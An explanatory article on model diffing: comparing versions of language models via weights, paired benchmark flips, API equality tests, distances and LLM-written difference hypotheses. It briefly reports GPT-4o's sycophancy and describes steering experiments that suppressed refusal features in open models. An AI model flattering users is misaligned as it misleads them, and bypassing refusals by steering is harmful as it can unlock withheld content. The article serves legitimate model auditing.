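# Tools for comparing machine-learning models beyond their weights and code

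## What a model diff is and why comparing weights or code is not enough

A model diff is a report, in terms a person can use, of how two machine-learning models differ in their capabilities, behaviours and internal concepts. The name comes from diff, a tool that programmers use to compare two versions of a program. It prints the lines that differ, so a reviewer who trusts the old version can read only those lines. People who train, deploy or audit AI models face a similar job whenever a developer replaces one version of a model with the next. Diff also runs on model files, but its output is nearly useless because of what a trained model consists of.

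### What a trained model consists of

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. Its code is a fairly short program that fixes the order of the arithmetic. Its weights, also known as parameters, are the numbers that the code multiplies by, billions of them in a current model, and training sets their values. While the model runs, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, the activation, which feeds the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula (softmax) turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

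$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If there were only three candidate tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model samples a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The activations and probabilities that produce the model's behaviour exist only for a particular input, so they aren't stored in the code or weight files.

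Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting the weights so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset, turning the base model into the fine-tuned model. Most of the released models examined in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and then reinforcement learning (RL), which typically rewards the model's own better answers. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and a diff can compare any two of them.

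### Why the files tell so little

Fine-tuning normally doesn't change the code that runs a model, so comparing the code of the base and fine-tuned versions finds no changes, however differently the two models behave.

Version-control tools compare weights crudely. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2023) note in *Git-Theta* that Git LFS, an extension for storing large files in the version-control system Git, can report only that two checkpoints are not bit-for-bit identical. Their own extension lists the parameter groups that have changed, typically whole matrices of weights, and uses a hashing step so that rounding noise does not count as a change. This helps with storing and merging models, as they intended, but a safety reviewer learns very little from knowing that a matrix in layer 13 has changed.

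The reviewer also cannot read the changed weights one by one. The number of changed weights depends on the kind of training. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared published checkpoints and found that supervised fine-tuning left between 0.6% and 18.8% of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning (RL) left between 36% and 92% unchanged. So the common claim that training changes almost every weight is true of supervised fine-tuning but not of RL, at least in the files that people download. Mukherjee and colleagues had reported higher figures for RL, 68.5% to 96%, but they treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues argue that any fixed tolerance is unreliable because bfloat16, the 16-bit number format common for such files, spaces its representable values more widely as they get larger.

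The number format also explains much of why weights appear not to change. According to Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, a weight $w$ stored in bfloat16 changes only if the update exceeds roughly $|w|/256$, or about 0.002 for a weight of 0.5. A single RL step moves a weight by something like 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 650 steps in the same direction. In their runs, about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same from one step to the next. The trainer also keeps a 32-bit copy in which the small steps add up, and almost all of those weights change at each step. In one run on a 30-billion-parameter model, *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that 0.54% of the 32-bit weights kept their value across a step.

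These counts don't track behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which its developer trained by RL for over 8,000 steps straight from a base model, shares 86% of its stored weights with that base by Mukherjee and colleagues' count, and the other 14% still comes to tens of billions of numbers. The positions of the changed weights are not very informative either. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread about evenly over nearly all the matrices, so no layer stands out. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that had started from the same checkpoint and gone through RL on different data, some on mathematics, some on code, some on a mixture. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that had changed in both models by the number that had changed in either. In the block they examined, this overlap averaged between 0.55 and 0.60 depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected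 by chance. They conclude that the starting model largely determines where the changes land, and the training data hardly matter. An overlap of 0.6 still leaves many weights that changed in only one of the two models, but one could not tell from the positions whether a model had been trained on mathematics or code.

### Every weight moves and no output does

Two networks can also differ in every weight and behave identically. For example, a network might have two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and two hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces a negative sum with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two units' values.

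| Weight | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ to unit 1 | 2 | −1 |
| $b$ to unit 1 | 1 | 3 |
| $a$ to unit 2 | −1 | 2 |
| $b$ to unit 2 | 3 | 1 |
| unit 1 to output | 4 | 5 |
| unit 2 to output | 5 | 4 |

When $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the hidden units in network 1 compute 4 and 5, and the output is $4 \cdot 4 + 5 \cdot 5 = 41$. In network 2 they compute 5 and 4, and the output is $5 \cdot 5 + 4 \cdot 4 = 41$. The two networks agree on every other input as well, because network 2 is network 1 with its hidden units swapped, along with their weights. Yet all six weights differ, and the straight-line distance between the two sets of weights is $\sqrt{28}$, about 5.3. Lowering only the last weight of network 1, from 5 to 4, gives a distance of just 1, but the output drops from 41 to 36. A smaller distance in weights can therefore come with a larger change in behaviour.

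Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit the swap to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and survey many similar changes that leave a network's output the same. A layer with ten hidden units has 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. With units like those above, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten also leaves the output unchanged. In the attention layers of transformers, the design behind current language models, a change to one weight matrix can exactly cancel a change to another. Even logits can differ without changing the probabilities, since 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0.

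How much this matters depends on the pair of models. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and changes them in small steps, so it is unlikely to reorder most of the units, and subtracting one set of weights from the other at least compares corresponding units. When two companies train their models from scratch, unit 1 in one model has no relation to unit 1 in the other, so subtracting their weights is meaningless even if the matrices have the same shape.

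Behaviour can also change without any training. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces a spell of worse answers from Claude in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Anthropic) traces further complaints to three changes that affected the programming assistant Claude Code and two related products, but not the API. Comparing the weight files would presumably have shown no difference in either case.

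### Where the idea comes from

Researchers compared neural networks long before anyone called it diffing. Benchmarks compare scores, and other work measures the overall similarity of two networks' activations as a number, which doesn't show what the differences are.

The phrase "model diffing" goes back to Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a forum post summarizing his understanding of Olah's opinions. Olah then led OpenAI's Clarity team, which studied the insides of neural networks. Hubinger described model diffing as systematically comparing models to find what differs "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions", and suggested that an overseer could use it to follow how a model evolves during training. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), from the AI company Anthropic, dates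 the team's own statement of the problem to 2018. This paper made the phrase popular. It applied the crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of concepts. It also noted that software reviewers read a program in increments, so perhaps they could review a model's safety by looking at how it has changed since the version already in use.

Comparing a new model with an older version is useful mainly because it can save effort and reveal risks that benchmarks miss. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks cover only the risks somebody has already thought of, because people write them. It likens auditing a whole model from scratch to searching a million lines of code for an unspecified flaw. If an update changed only 50 lines, a reviewer would read just those 50. The analogy holds only if most of the model stays the same after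 an update. Lindsey and colleagues offer some support for this, citing a finding that dictionaries of concepts made for a base model largely work on its fine-tuned versions. The old version must also be trustworthy, because a diff does not show flaws that both versions share.

Some researchers use "model diff" only for internal changes that fine-tuning introduces. LessWrong's *Model Diffing* page describes this narrower use. The wider sense also includes capabilities and outward behaviour, so it suits someone who has to approve or reject a new version and cares first about what it will do.

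### What a useful diff contains

A difference hypothesis is a sentence claiming that two models differ, such as "The new model is more sycophantic", meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. That sentence is too vague to check or act on. A useful diff would add when the change appears, how often it appears, how strong it is, and the evidence for it. Here is an invented example: "When users present a business plan as their own and ask for an opinion, the new model leaves out the plan's main flaw in 34 of 100 answers, and the old one in 9 of 100. Two readers judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them."

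A model diff should state the conditions under which behavior changes, because a change that appears on only one sort of prompt disappears into an average. It should give separate figures for how often the change occurs and how strong it is, because a slightly warmer tone in every answer and a dangerous instruction in one answer out of ten thousand call for different responses. It should also include the evidence, so that others can repeat the test. Anthropic cites the sycophancy that emerged in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 as a change worth catching, and suggests that a diff against the previous version could have flagged it before release, though this is a conjecture that no one has tested.

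The kind of change also matters. A capability is something a model can do when someone tries hard to elicit it, such as solving a class of equations. A tendency is what the model does without such effort, such as how readily it refuses. Style covers length, tone and layout, and knowledge covers the facts the model can reproduce. Internal representations are how activations encode concepts, and a change in them may have no visible effect.

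A model's tendencies are easy to confuse with its abilities. Anthropic's researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B often refused requests for copyrighted text. When they suppressed the internal concept behind the refusals, the model tried to comply, produced a short snippet and then started making text up. The model tended to refuse, but it mostly lacked the knowledge that the refusals seemed to protect. Conversely, a lower test score does not prove that a model has lost an ability. Lindsey and colleagues point to results suggesting that fine-tuning can mask an ability in a way that is easy to reverse.

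### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to represent one recognisable concept. An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of the numbers. A single number is a poor guide to any one concept because networks appear to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, and so spread each concept over many of them. This idea is called the superposition hypothesis.

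A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. From an activation $a$ it computes a strength for each feature in a large dictionary, $f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,a + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{a} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$. Training minimises

$$\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \|d_i\|$$

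where $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, is the direction of feature $i$. The first term rewards an accurate copy and the second pushes most strengths to zero, so that a few features account for each activation. A person, or another model, then names a feature after reading the texts on which it is strongest. This often fails. Lindsey and colleagues could make no immediate sense of most of their model-exclusive features, those that their tool assigned to only one of the two models.

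Steering means adding or removing a feature while the model generates text, to see how the output changes. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed a feature they had named "Chinese Communist Party alignment" in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre; when they amplified it, the model made strongly pro-government statements. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature produced claims of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The Llama result is weaker evidence because it shows that the feature can produce the behaviour, but not whether it does so in ordinary use.

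### What each level of access allows

Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect its activations. Many commercial models return only text, and some also return token probabilities. Those probabilities are much more useful than text alone for detecting rare behaviour. If a model does something in one answer out of 10,000, a tester who reads 1,000 answers has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Token probabilities can show that the model is more likely to produce a piece of text, even if it never wrote that text during testing.

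| Access held | Tools it allows | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Benchmarks; the same prompts for both models, with a person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares texts) reading the answers; an auditing agent (a language model with tools and instructions to investigate another model) | Changes in capability, tendency, style and knowledge on the prompts that somebody tried, but few rare behaviours |
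| Token probabilities | All of the above, and a comparison of the probabilities that both models give to the same next token | Small shifts and rare behaviours that samples of text would miss, without the reason for them |
| Full weights | All of the above, and sparse autoencoders, crosscoders, direct comparison of activations, and steering | Which internal concepts differ and whether a concept drives a behaviour, but not what in training put it there |

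## Measuring which capabilities changed and by how much

The cheapest model diff subtracts two benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Suppose the old model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one 81%. That looks like a small gain. Matching the results question by question tells the tester more:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
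| **Old model right** | 750 | 50 |
| **Old model wrong** | 60 | 140 |

The new model got 60 questions right that the old model got wrong, and got 50 wrong that the old model got right. These 110 flips make up 11% of all results. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call each of the 50 losses a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong, which here is 50 of 800, or 6.25%.

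McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the net gain could be luck. It ignores the 890 questions on which the models did equally well and compares the two kinds of flip:

$$\frac{(60-50)^2}{60+50} = 0.91$$

If the two models were equally accurate, each changed answer would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and this statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons. Here it is 0.91, so the tester can't conclude that the new model is better. With 12 answers gained and 2 lost, the score would also rise by one point, but the statistic would be 100/14, or 7.1, and the gain would be significant.

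The test concerns only the net gain, so a non-significant result doesn't mean that nothing changed. For this reason, *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), which tracks results as developers revise a prompt, reports the net difference separately from churn, the extent of change in both directions.

### How many answers break in an update

Because models sample their tokens, the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. So if two models answer a question differently once, their capabilities may not differ. Evaluators can account for this by asking each question many times and comparing how often each model gets it right.

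*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 public questions, asking each model every question 50 times. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. As a check, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and reran the procedure. In at least 95% of the shuffles, no question counted as changed.

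Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, similarly tested smaller open-weight models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times. He used the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where it helps decide whether a patient has really improved. The index divides the change in a score by the standard error of that change, and the change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

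| Update | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
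| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 (8B) | MMLU-Pro (four academic subjects) | +1.6 | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) to Qwen 3 (8B) | MMLU-Pro | +2.8 | 15.3% | 12.7% |

Every row shows both gains and losses, including the rows where the score fell. The rates for the OpenAI models are probably higher than an ordinary user would see, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often succeeded on some runs and failed on others. They rejected GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro because too few questions there gave such mixed results.

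The rows for the small models are less reliable. Cacioli found 254 worsened questions for Qwen, but randomly relabelling the two versions could produce that many (the chance threshold was 299). His Llama counts are also inconsistent, with 426 reliably changed questions in one part of the paper and an implied 591 in another.

Repeated runs cost money, and most published comparisons use one run. Xu and Wu tested how well single runs detect regressions by drawing one run per question and model from their archive. Of 202 reliable regressions, 87 appeared in the single runs as right answers turning wrong, 105 as no change and 10 as improvements. Only about half of the 175 right-to-wrong flips in the single runs were reliable regressions.

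Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough to measure performance on the whole set reliably, but they're too few to establish a change on any single question. Even if the old model were right all three times and the new one wrong all three times, the probability of such a large difference when nothing had changed would be one in ten by Fisher's exact test.

Variation between runs matters when reading older figures, and Sheng and Lu's. They compared pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, running each model once and always picking the most probable token. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each older model solved between 43 and 125 of the problems they kept, and each update broke between 10 and 17 of those solutions. The updates raised average accuracy across all their tasks by 4 to 20 points. Some of the broken solutions are presumably borderline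 cases that a second run would have reversed.

Many capabilities have no answer key, so testers use an LLM judge, whose grades can change when it is upgraded. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026), models graded how well a passage answered a search query, and the researchers compared the grades with those of human assessors. On the same 2019 data, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with one grading prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. A tester who upgrades the judge between scoring the old model and the new one therefore can't tell how much of the difference comes from the judge, so the same version should score both sets of answers.

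### Testing whether two models behave the same

A benchmark covers only its own questions. Equality tests compare the whole distribution of text that two models produce for some set of prompts. They're most useful when a customer reaches a model through an API, an interface to a model running on another company's computers, because the company can change the model without telling anyone. For instance, it can quantize the model, storing its weights less precisely to save money.

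Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a sample of completions from a reference model $P$ with a sample from the API $Q$. They score the likeness $k$ of two completions of the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then compares likeness within each sample to likeness across the samples:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q)$$

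where each $\bar{k}$ is an average over pairs of different completions. For example, suppose the reference model wrote "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API wrote "the dog sat" and "a dog ran". The reference completions share two words and the API's share one. The four cross pairs share 2, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 1. The MMD is $2 + 1 - 2 \cdot 1 = 1$. If both samples came from the same distribution, it would be about 0 on average.

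The tester needs to know how far the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two samples strays from 0 by chance when both come from the same model. Gao and colleagues drew many pairs of samples from the reference model and computed the MMD of each pair. They concluded that the API differed if its MMD exceeded 95% of those values. Repeatedly shuffling the completions between the two samples and recomputing the MMD also works, and it avoids the extra queries to the reference model.

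One test compares models by their completions of 25 Wikipedia snippets, with about ten completions per snippet. It detected quantized models and models with a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made) in a median of 77.4% of trials. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on code for 42 steps changed its Wikipedia completions enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the time.

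"Model Equality Testing" tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model offered by one of nine companies in summer 2024. The outputs of 11 endpoints differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had released. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, co-founded Together AI.

Outputs can differ without a loss of quality. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the MMD and the gap in accuracy on programming problems ($R^2 = 0.39$). Some pairs of models produced very different text but had similar accuracy because both failed nearly every problem, in different ways.

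Token probabilities allow a much cheaper test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Because these values fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, they repeat the request ten times for each version and average the values for each token. They then take the mean absolute difference between the two versions' averages.

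The method's sensitivity was measured on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. Its area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that an altered model gets a higher test statistic than an unaltered one, was 0.915. Gao and colleagues' MMD test scored 0.670, and a test based on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The gap between 0.915 and 0.878 may be noise, since the confidence intervals overlap. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with this method, $146 with the MMD test and $332 with the algebra questions. However, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the probabilities the method needs.

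*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting changes at endpoints that return only text. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied. Models divide each logit by a setting called the temperature before computing probabilities, so a low temperature magnifies small differences. At a temperature of 0.01, two tied tokens each come up half the time, and raising one logit by 0.01 lifts that token to 73%. At a temperature of 1, the same change would lift it to 50.2%. If one token leads clearly, the model returns it every time at a low temperature, and a small change goes unnoticed.

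The researchers find near-ties by sending random inputs three times each and keeping the inputs that produced different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs they tried. They report that the method performs about as well as methods that read probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only tests.

An auditor with a local copy of the reference model can also use the Rank-based Uniformity Test, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises. For each prompt, the auditor draws one completion from the API and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the API's completion among them by the probability the copy gives each one. If the two models are the same, the ranks spread evenly.

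All these tests can detect a silent change, but they are of little use to a reviewer comparing two announced versions, who already knows that the models differ.

### Distances between models

A distance measures how much two models differ, rather than only whether they do. Some distances, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compare token probabilities. The KL divergence between the old model's probabilities $p$ and the new model's $q$ is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$, averaged over the positions in a text. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% in the old model. If the new model swaps the last two, giving 67%, 9% and 24%, the divergence is about 0.15. If it instead raises the probability of the first token, giving 88%, 9% and 3%, the divergence is also about 0.15.

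Other distances compare mistakes. In the opening example, the models were both right or both wrong on 89% of the questions. Two unrelated models with the same scores would agree on $0.80 \cdot 0.81 + 0.20 \cdot 0.19$, or 68.6%, by chance. Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible, is

$$\frac{0.890 - 0.686}{1 - 0.686} \approx 0.65$$

If the new model had gained 12 correct answers and lost 2, the figure would have been about 0.96. The figure can therefore distinguish two updates with the same score gain, but it doesn't show in which subjects the answers changed.

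Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations. The tester runs both models on the same texts and makes a grid for each model, recording how similar its activations are for every pair of texts. After centring the grids $K$ and $L$ so that their rows and columns average zero, the tester computes

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

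which is 1 if the two grids have the same pattern. Swapping hidden units, which changed every weight in the earlier two-unit network, leaves CKA at exactly 1. The activations of the two models can also have different lengths. Sheng and Lu used a plainer measure, the cosine distance between the two models' activations for the same text, and could apply it to only three of their five main pairs because the others had activations of different lengths.

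None of these numbers shows how the models differ. Each is an average over many texts, so a change that affects one text in 10,000 barely moves it, and quite different changes can give the same value.

Sheng and Lu tested whether a large distance between the old and new models on a question indicates that the update broke the answer, and found that it depends on the task. Distances based on token probabilities helped most often on programming and harder mathematics. On multiple-choice questions, the new model's own confidence was the best guide. No measure was best for every update.

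### Breaking a score gap into parts

The next step is to divide the questions into groups and compare the models within each. Cacioli used 500 questions from each of four subjects. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics, while Qwen 3 improved in physics but got worse at law.

Results for small groups of questions can mislead, because a comparison across many such groups is likely to turn up a large change by chance. Xu and Wu report that GPT-5.5's score fell from 54.5% to 27.0% in military science, but that group had only four questions.

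Grouping by subject only works if someone has labelled the questions in advance. BehaviorBox, the tool in Tjuatja and Neubig's *BEHAVIORBOX* (2025), finds the groups itself. It looks at how well two models predict words in existing text:

1. It takes about 80 million words of web pages, books, code, papers and encyclopedia articles. For each word, it records the probability that each of the two models gave it.
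2. It runs the text through a third model, Longformer, which represents each word in its context as 768 numbers. Adding the two probabilities makes 770.
3. It trains a sparse autoencoder on these lists, with a dictionary of 3,000 features, and scales up the two probabilities so that the 768 context numbers don't swamp them.
4. For each feature, it collects up to 50 words on which the feature is strongest. It keeps the feature if the median gap between the models' probabilities is above 0.1, or if one model's probability is typically more than 2.7 times the other's.
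5. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes a label for each group and then checks it. The researchers correct or discard the bad ones by hand.

These features describe the text, not the internals of either model. Crosscoders can also help explain a benchmark gap, but they require both models' weights.

Tjuatja and Neubig applied BehaviorBox to Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Perplexity, the usual overall measure of prediction, is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.9 and its chat version 13.9, but the chat version predicted better on 17 of the 26 features that BehaviorBox found between them, many of them concerning narrative style, web markup and particular turns of phrase. Comparing Llama and OLMo models of the same size produced the most features, even though their perplexities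 differed by less than 0.1. OLMo, for example, was better at predicting commas and semicolons used as separators, and Llama at predicting quotation marks.

To see whether their findings about how models predict words in existing text also held for text the models write, Tjuatja and Neubig chose eight strings from the features and counted them in 500 texts written by each 13-billion-parameter model. Six of the eight appeared significantly more often in the expected model's texts, which is encouraging, though the differences are mostly in punctuation and layout. The tool also can't find differences on kinds of text that its corpus lacks, and better prediction of words is only indirect evidence that a model can solve a problem.

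Skill profiles describe a gap in terms of abilities. A person or a language model rates every question, on a scale from 0 to 5 say, for how much it demands of each of several abilities, such as reasoning or specialist knowledge. The tester then fits a curve for each ability:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\theta - d)}}$$

where $d$ is the demand of the question, $s$ sets how steep the curve is, and $\theta$ is the model's level, the demand at which it succeeds half the time. As an invented example with $s = 2$, suppose an update raises a model's reasoning level from 3.1 to 3.6 and lowers its knowledge level from 4.0 to 3.4. A benchmark that needs both might show no change. On a question with a reasoning demand of 3.3 and little else, the curve predicts a rise from 40% to 65%. So the profile makes predictions about questions that nobody has tried yet, and a tester can check them.

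The ratings are the weak point because questions that require a lot of reasoning tend to require knowledge as well. The fit can't separate the two unless the benchmark has questions that are high on one and low on the other.

Even a crude difficulty rating can show where a model improved. SuperGPQA labels its questions easy, middle or hard. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, overall accuracy rose by 3.8 points, with gains of 8.4 points on the easy questions, 2.7 on the middle ones and 0.1 on the hard ones. Most readers would have wrongly inferred from the overall gain alone that the newer model could answer harder questions on this benchmark.

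### Lost ability or refusal to use it

A model can lose a point because it no longer knows the answer, declines to give it, or gives it in a form that the scoring program rejects. The reason matters a great deal to a safety reviewer. If a new version scores lower on questions about dangerous biology because it refuses them, a user who gets around the refusal can still get the answers, whereas much less can be recovered if training removed the knowledge.

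The first step is to classify each failure. Xu and Wu sorted responses into correct, wrong, refusal, format failure and two rarer kinds. On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 585 fewer correct responses than GPT-5.5 out of 15,000. Wrong responses rose by only 6 and refusals fell by 2, while format failures rose by 581. Under a scoring rule that allows surface formatting differences, the drop shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. So almost none of the drop came from a lost ability to do the task, though the format failures would still break software that needs the exact format.

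Refusals make scores harder to compare, because models don't decline questions at random. Suppose an old model attempts all 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, and its successor gets 760 right, gets 100 wrong and declines 140. The score has fallen from 80% to 76%. The new model's accuracy on the questions it attempted is 88%, but that may overstate its ability, because it may have declined the hardest ones. If it had answered every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 76% to 90%. The drop in score alone therefore can't show whether the model got weaker.

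*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) presents ReFrain, a system that lets a model that answers questions about images decline to answer. ReFrain leaves the answering model unchanged, so any correct answer it loses is one it withheld. The researchers used separate images to set the threshold for declining, based on how many originally correct answers it would withhold.

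For an ordinary update, the tester has to go back to the questions the model declined. Rewording them, asking for a best guess or steering against the internal feature behind the refusals may bring out answers. If those answers are right more often than guessing would allow, the model had the ability. Wrong answers are harder to interpret, and the answers were mostly wrong when Anthropic suppressed GPT-OSS-20B's refusals. The model may lack the knowledge, or fine-tuning may have masked it and the tester may not have tried hard enough to bring it out.

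## Describing differences in outputs on a fixed set of prompts

To find changes that no benchmark measures, a tester can give two models the same prompts, pair up the answers and look for patterns. People often do this by reading the answers themselves, but a thousand pairs of long answers take days to read. A reader can also mistake random variation between samples for a consistent difference between the models.

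Spotlight, the tool in *What's the Difference?* (2025), uses data mining to find sets of tokens that occur systematically more often in one group of answers, and a person then interprets them. Two other kinds of pipeline generate hypotheses about the differences automatically. In an LLM pipeline, a language model reads each pair of answers and notes how they differ. In an SAE pipeline, a sparse autoencoder labels the concepts in every answer, and a program finds which concepts appear more often in one model's answers. Both pipelines need only the text of the answers, so they also work on commercial models.

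### Having a language model take notes

VibeCheck is the LLM pipeline that Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, built to put a model's "vibe" into words. They define a vibe as an axis with a description at each end, such as formal at the low end and friendly at the high end. The usual settings are these:

1. GPT-4o reads 20 prompts with both models' answers, five at a time, and proposes axes along which the answers differ.
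2. An embedding model turns each axis into a list of numbers, so that axes with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm groups them, and GPT-4o merges the duplicates until about ten remain.
3. Two cheaper models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B, judge a separate set of answer pairs. For each axis, a pair scores 1 if model A is higher, −1 if model B is higher and 0 for a tie. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie.
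4. The program drops an axis if the judges barely agree beyond chance or if its separability, the average score over all pairs, is below 0.05. If model A is friendlier in 40 pairs out of 100, model B in 15 and the rest are ties, the separability is 0.25.
5. A simple classifier uses the scores to guess which model wrote which answer. GPT-4o then looks at the pairs that the classifier got wrong and proposes new axes, and the process repeats, usually for three rounds.

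Dunlap and colleagues checked VibeCheck's results against an older study in which 200 people had compared answers by GPT-3.5 with answers by humans. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, such as GPT-3.5 being more formal and showing less emotion. It didn't find that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts, or that it stuck to the literal question while humans wandered or inferred a hidden meaning. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these misses to GPT-4o, the model that proposes the axes, because it may share these weaknesses.

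They also compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. Llama was funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. The discovered axes identified which model wrote an answer about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for ten generic axes that GPT-4o had listed without seeing any answers. Both sets of axes predicted which answer users preferred about 60% of the time. After one round, accuracy at telling the models apart was 65% on science, mathematics and coding prompts and 74% on writing and chat prompts.

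Two runs of VibeCheck on the same models can produce different axes. It's also poorly suited to models of very different ability, since the axes may mostly describe which model answered correctly. Dunlap and colleagues avoided this on mathematics problems by keeping only those that both models had solved. On these problems, the axes predicted which model had written a solution 97% of the time, mainly because Llama 3.1 405B put its steps under headings and explained too much.

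### An improved version

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the LLM pipeline. They collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Flash then read one pair of answers at a time and listed the differences, such as "Model B is more verbose".

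Before computing embeddings, the program replaces "Model A" and "Model B" with the same placeholder. Otherwise "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" might end up in different clusters, although both are about length. The program records which model each note named. After clustering, Gemini 2.5 Flash summarises each group of notes as one testable sentence, and the program assigns it to the model that most of the notes named. If a cluster has 40 notes about brevity and 34 name model B, the hypothesis becomes "Model B gives shorter answers". If only 24 name model B, the program discards the cluster because 60% is below the required 65%.

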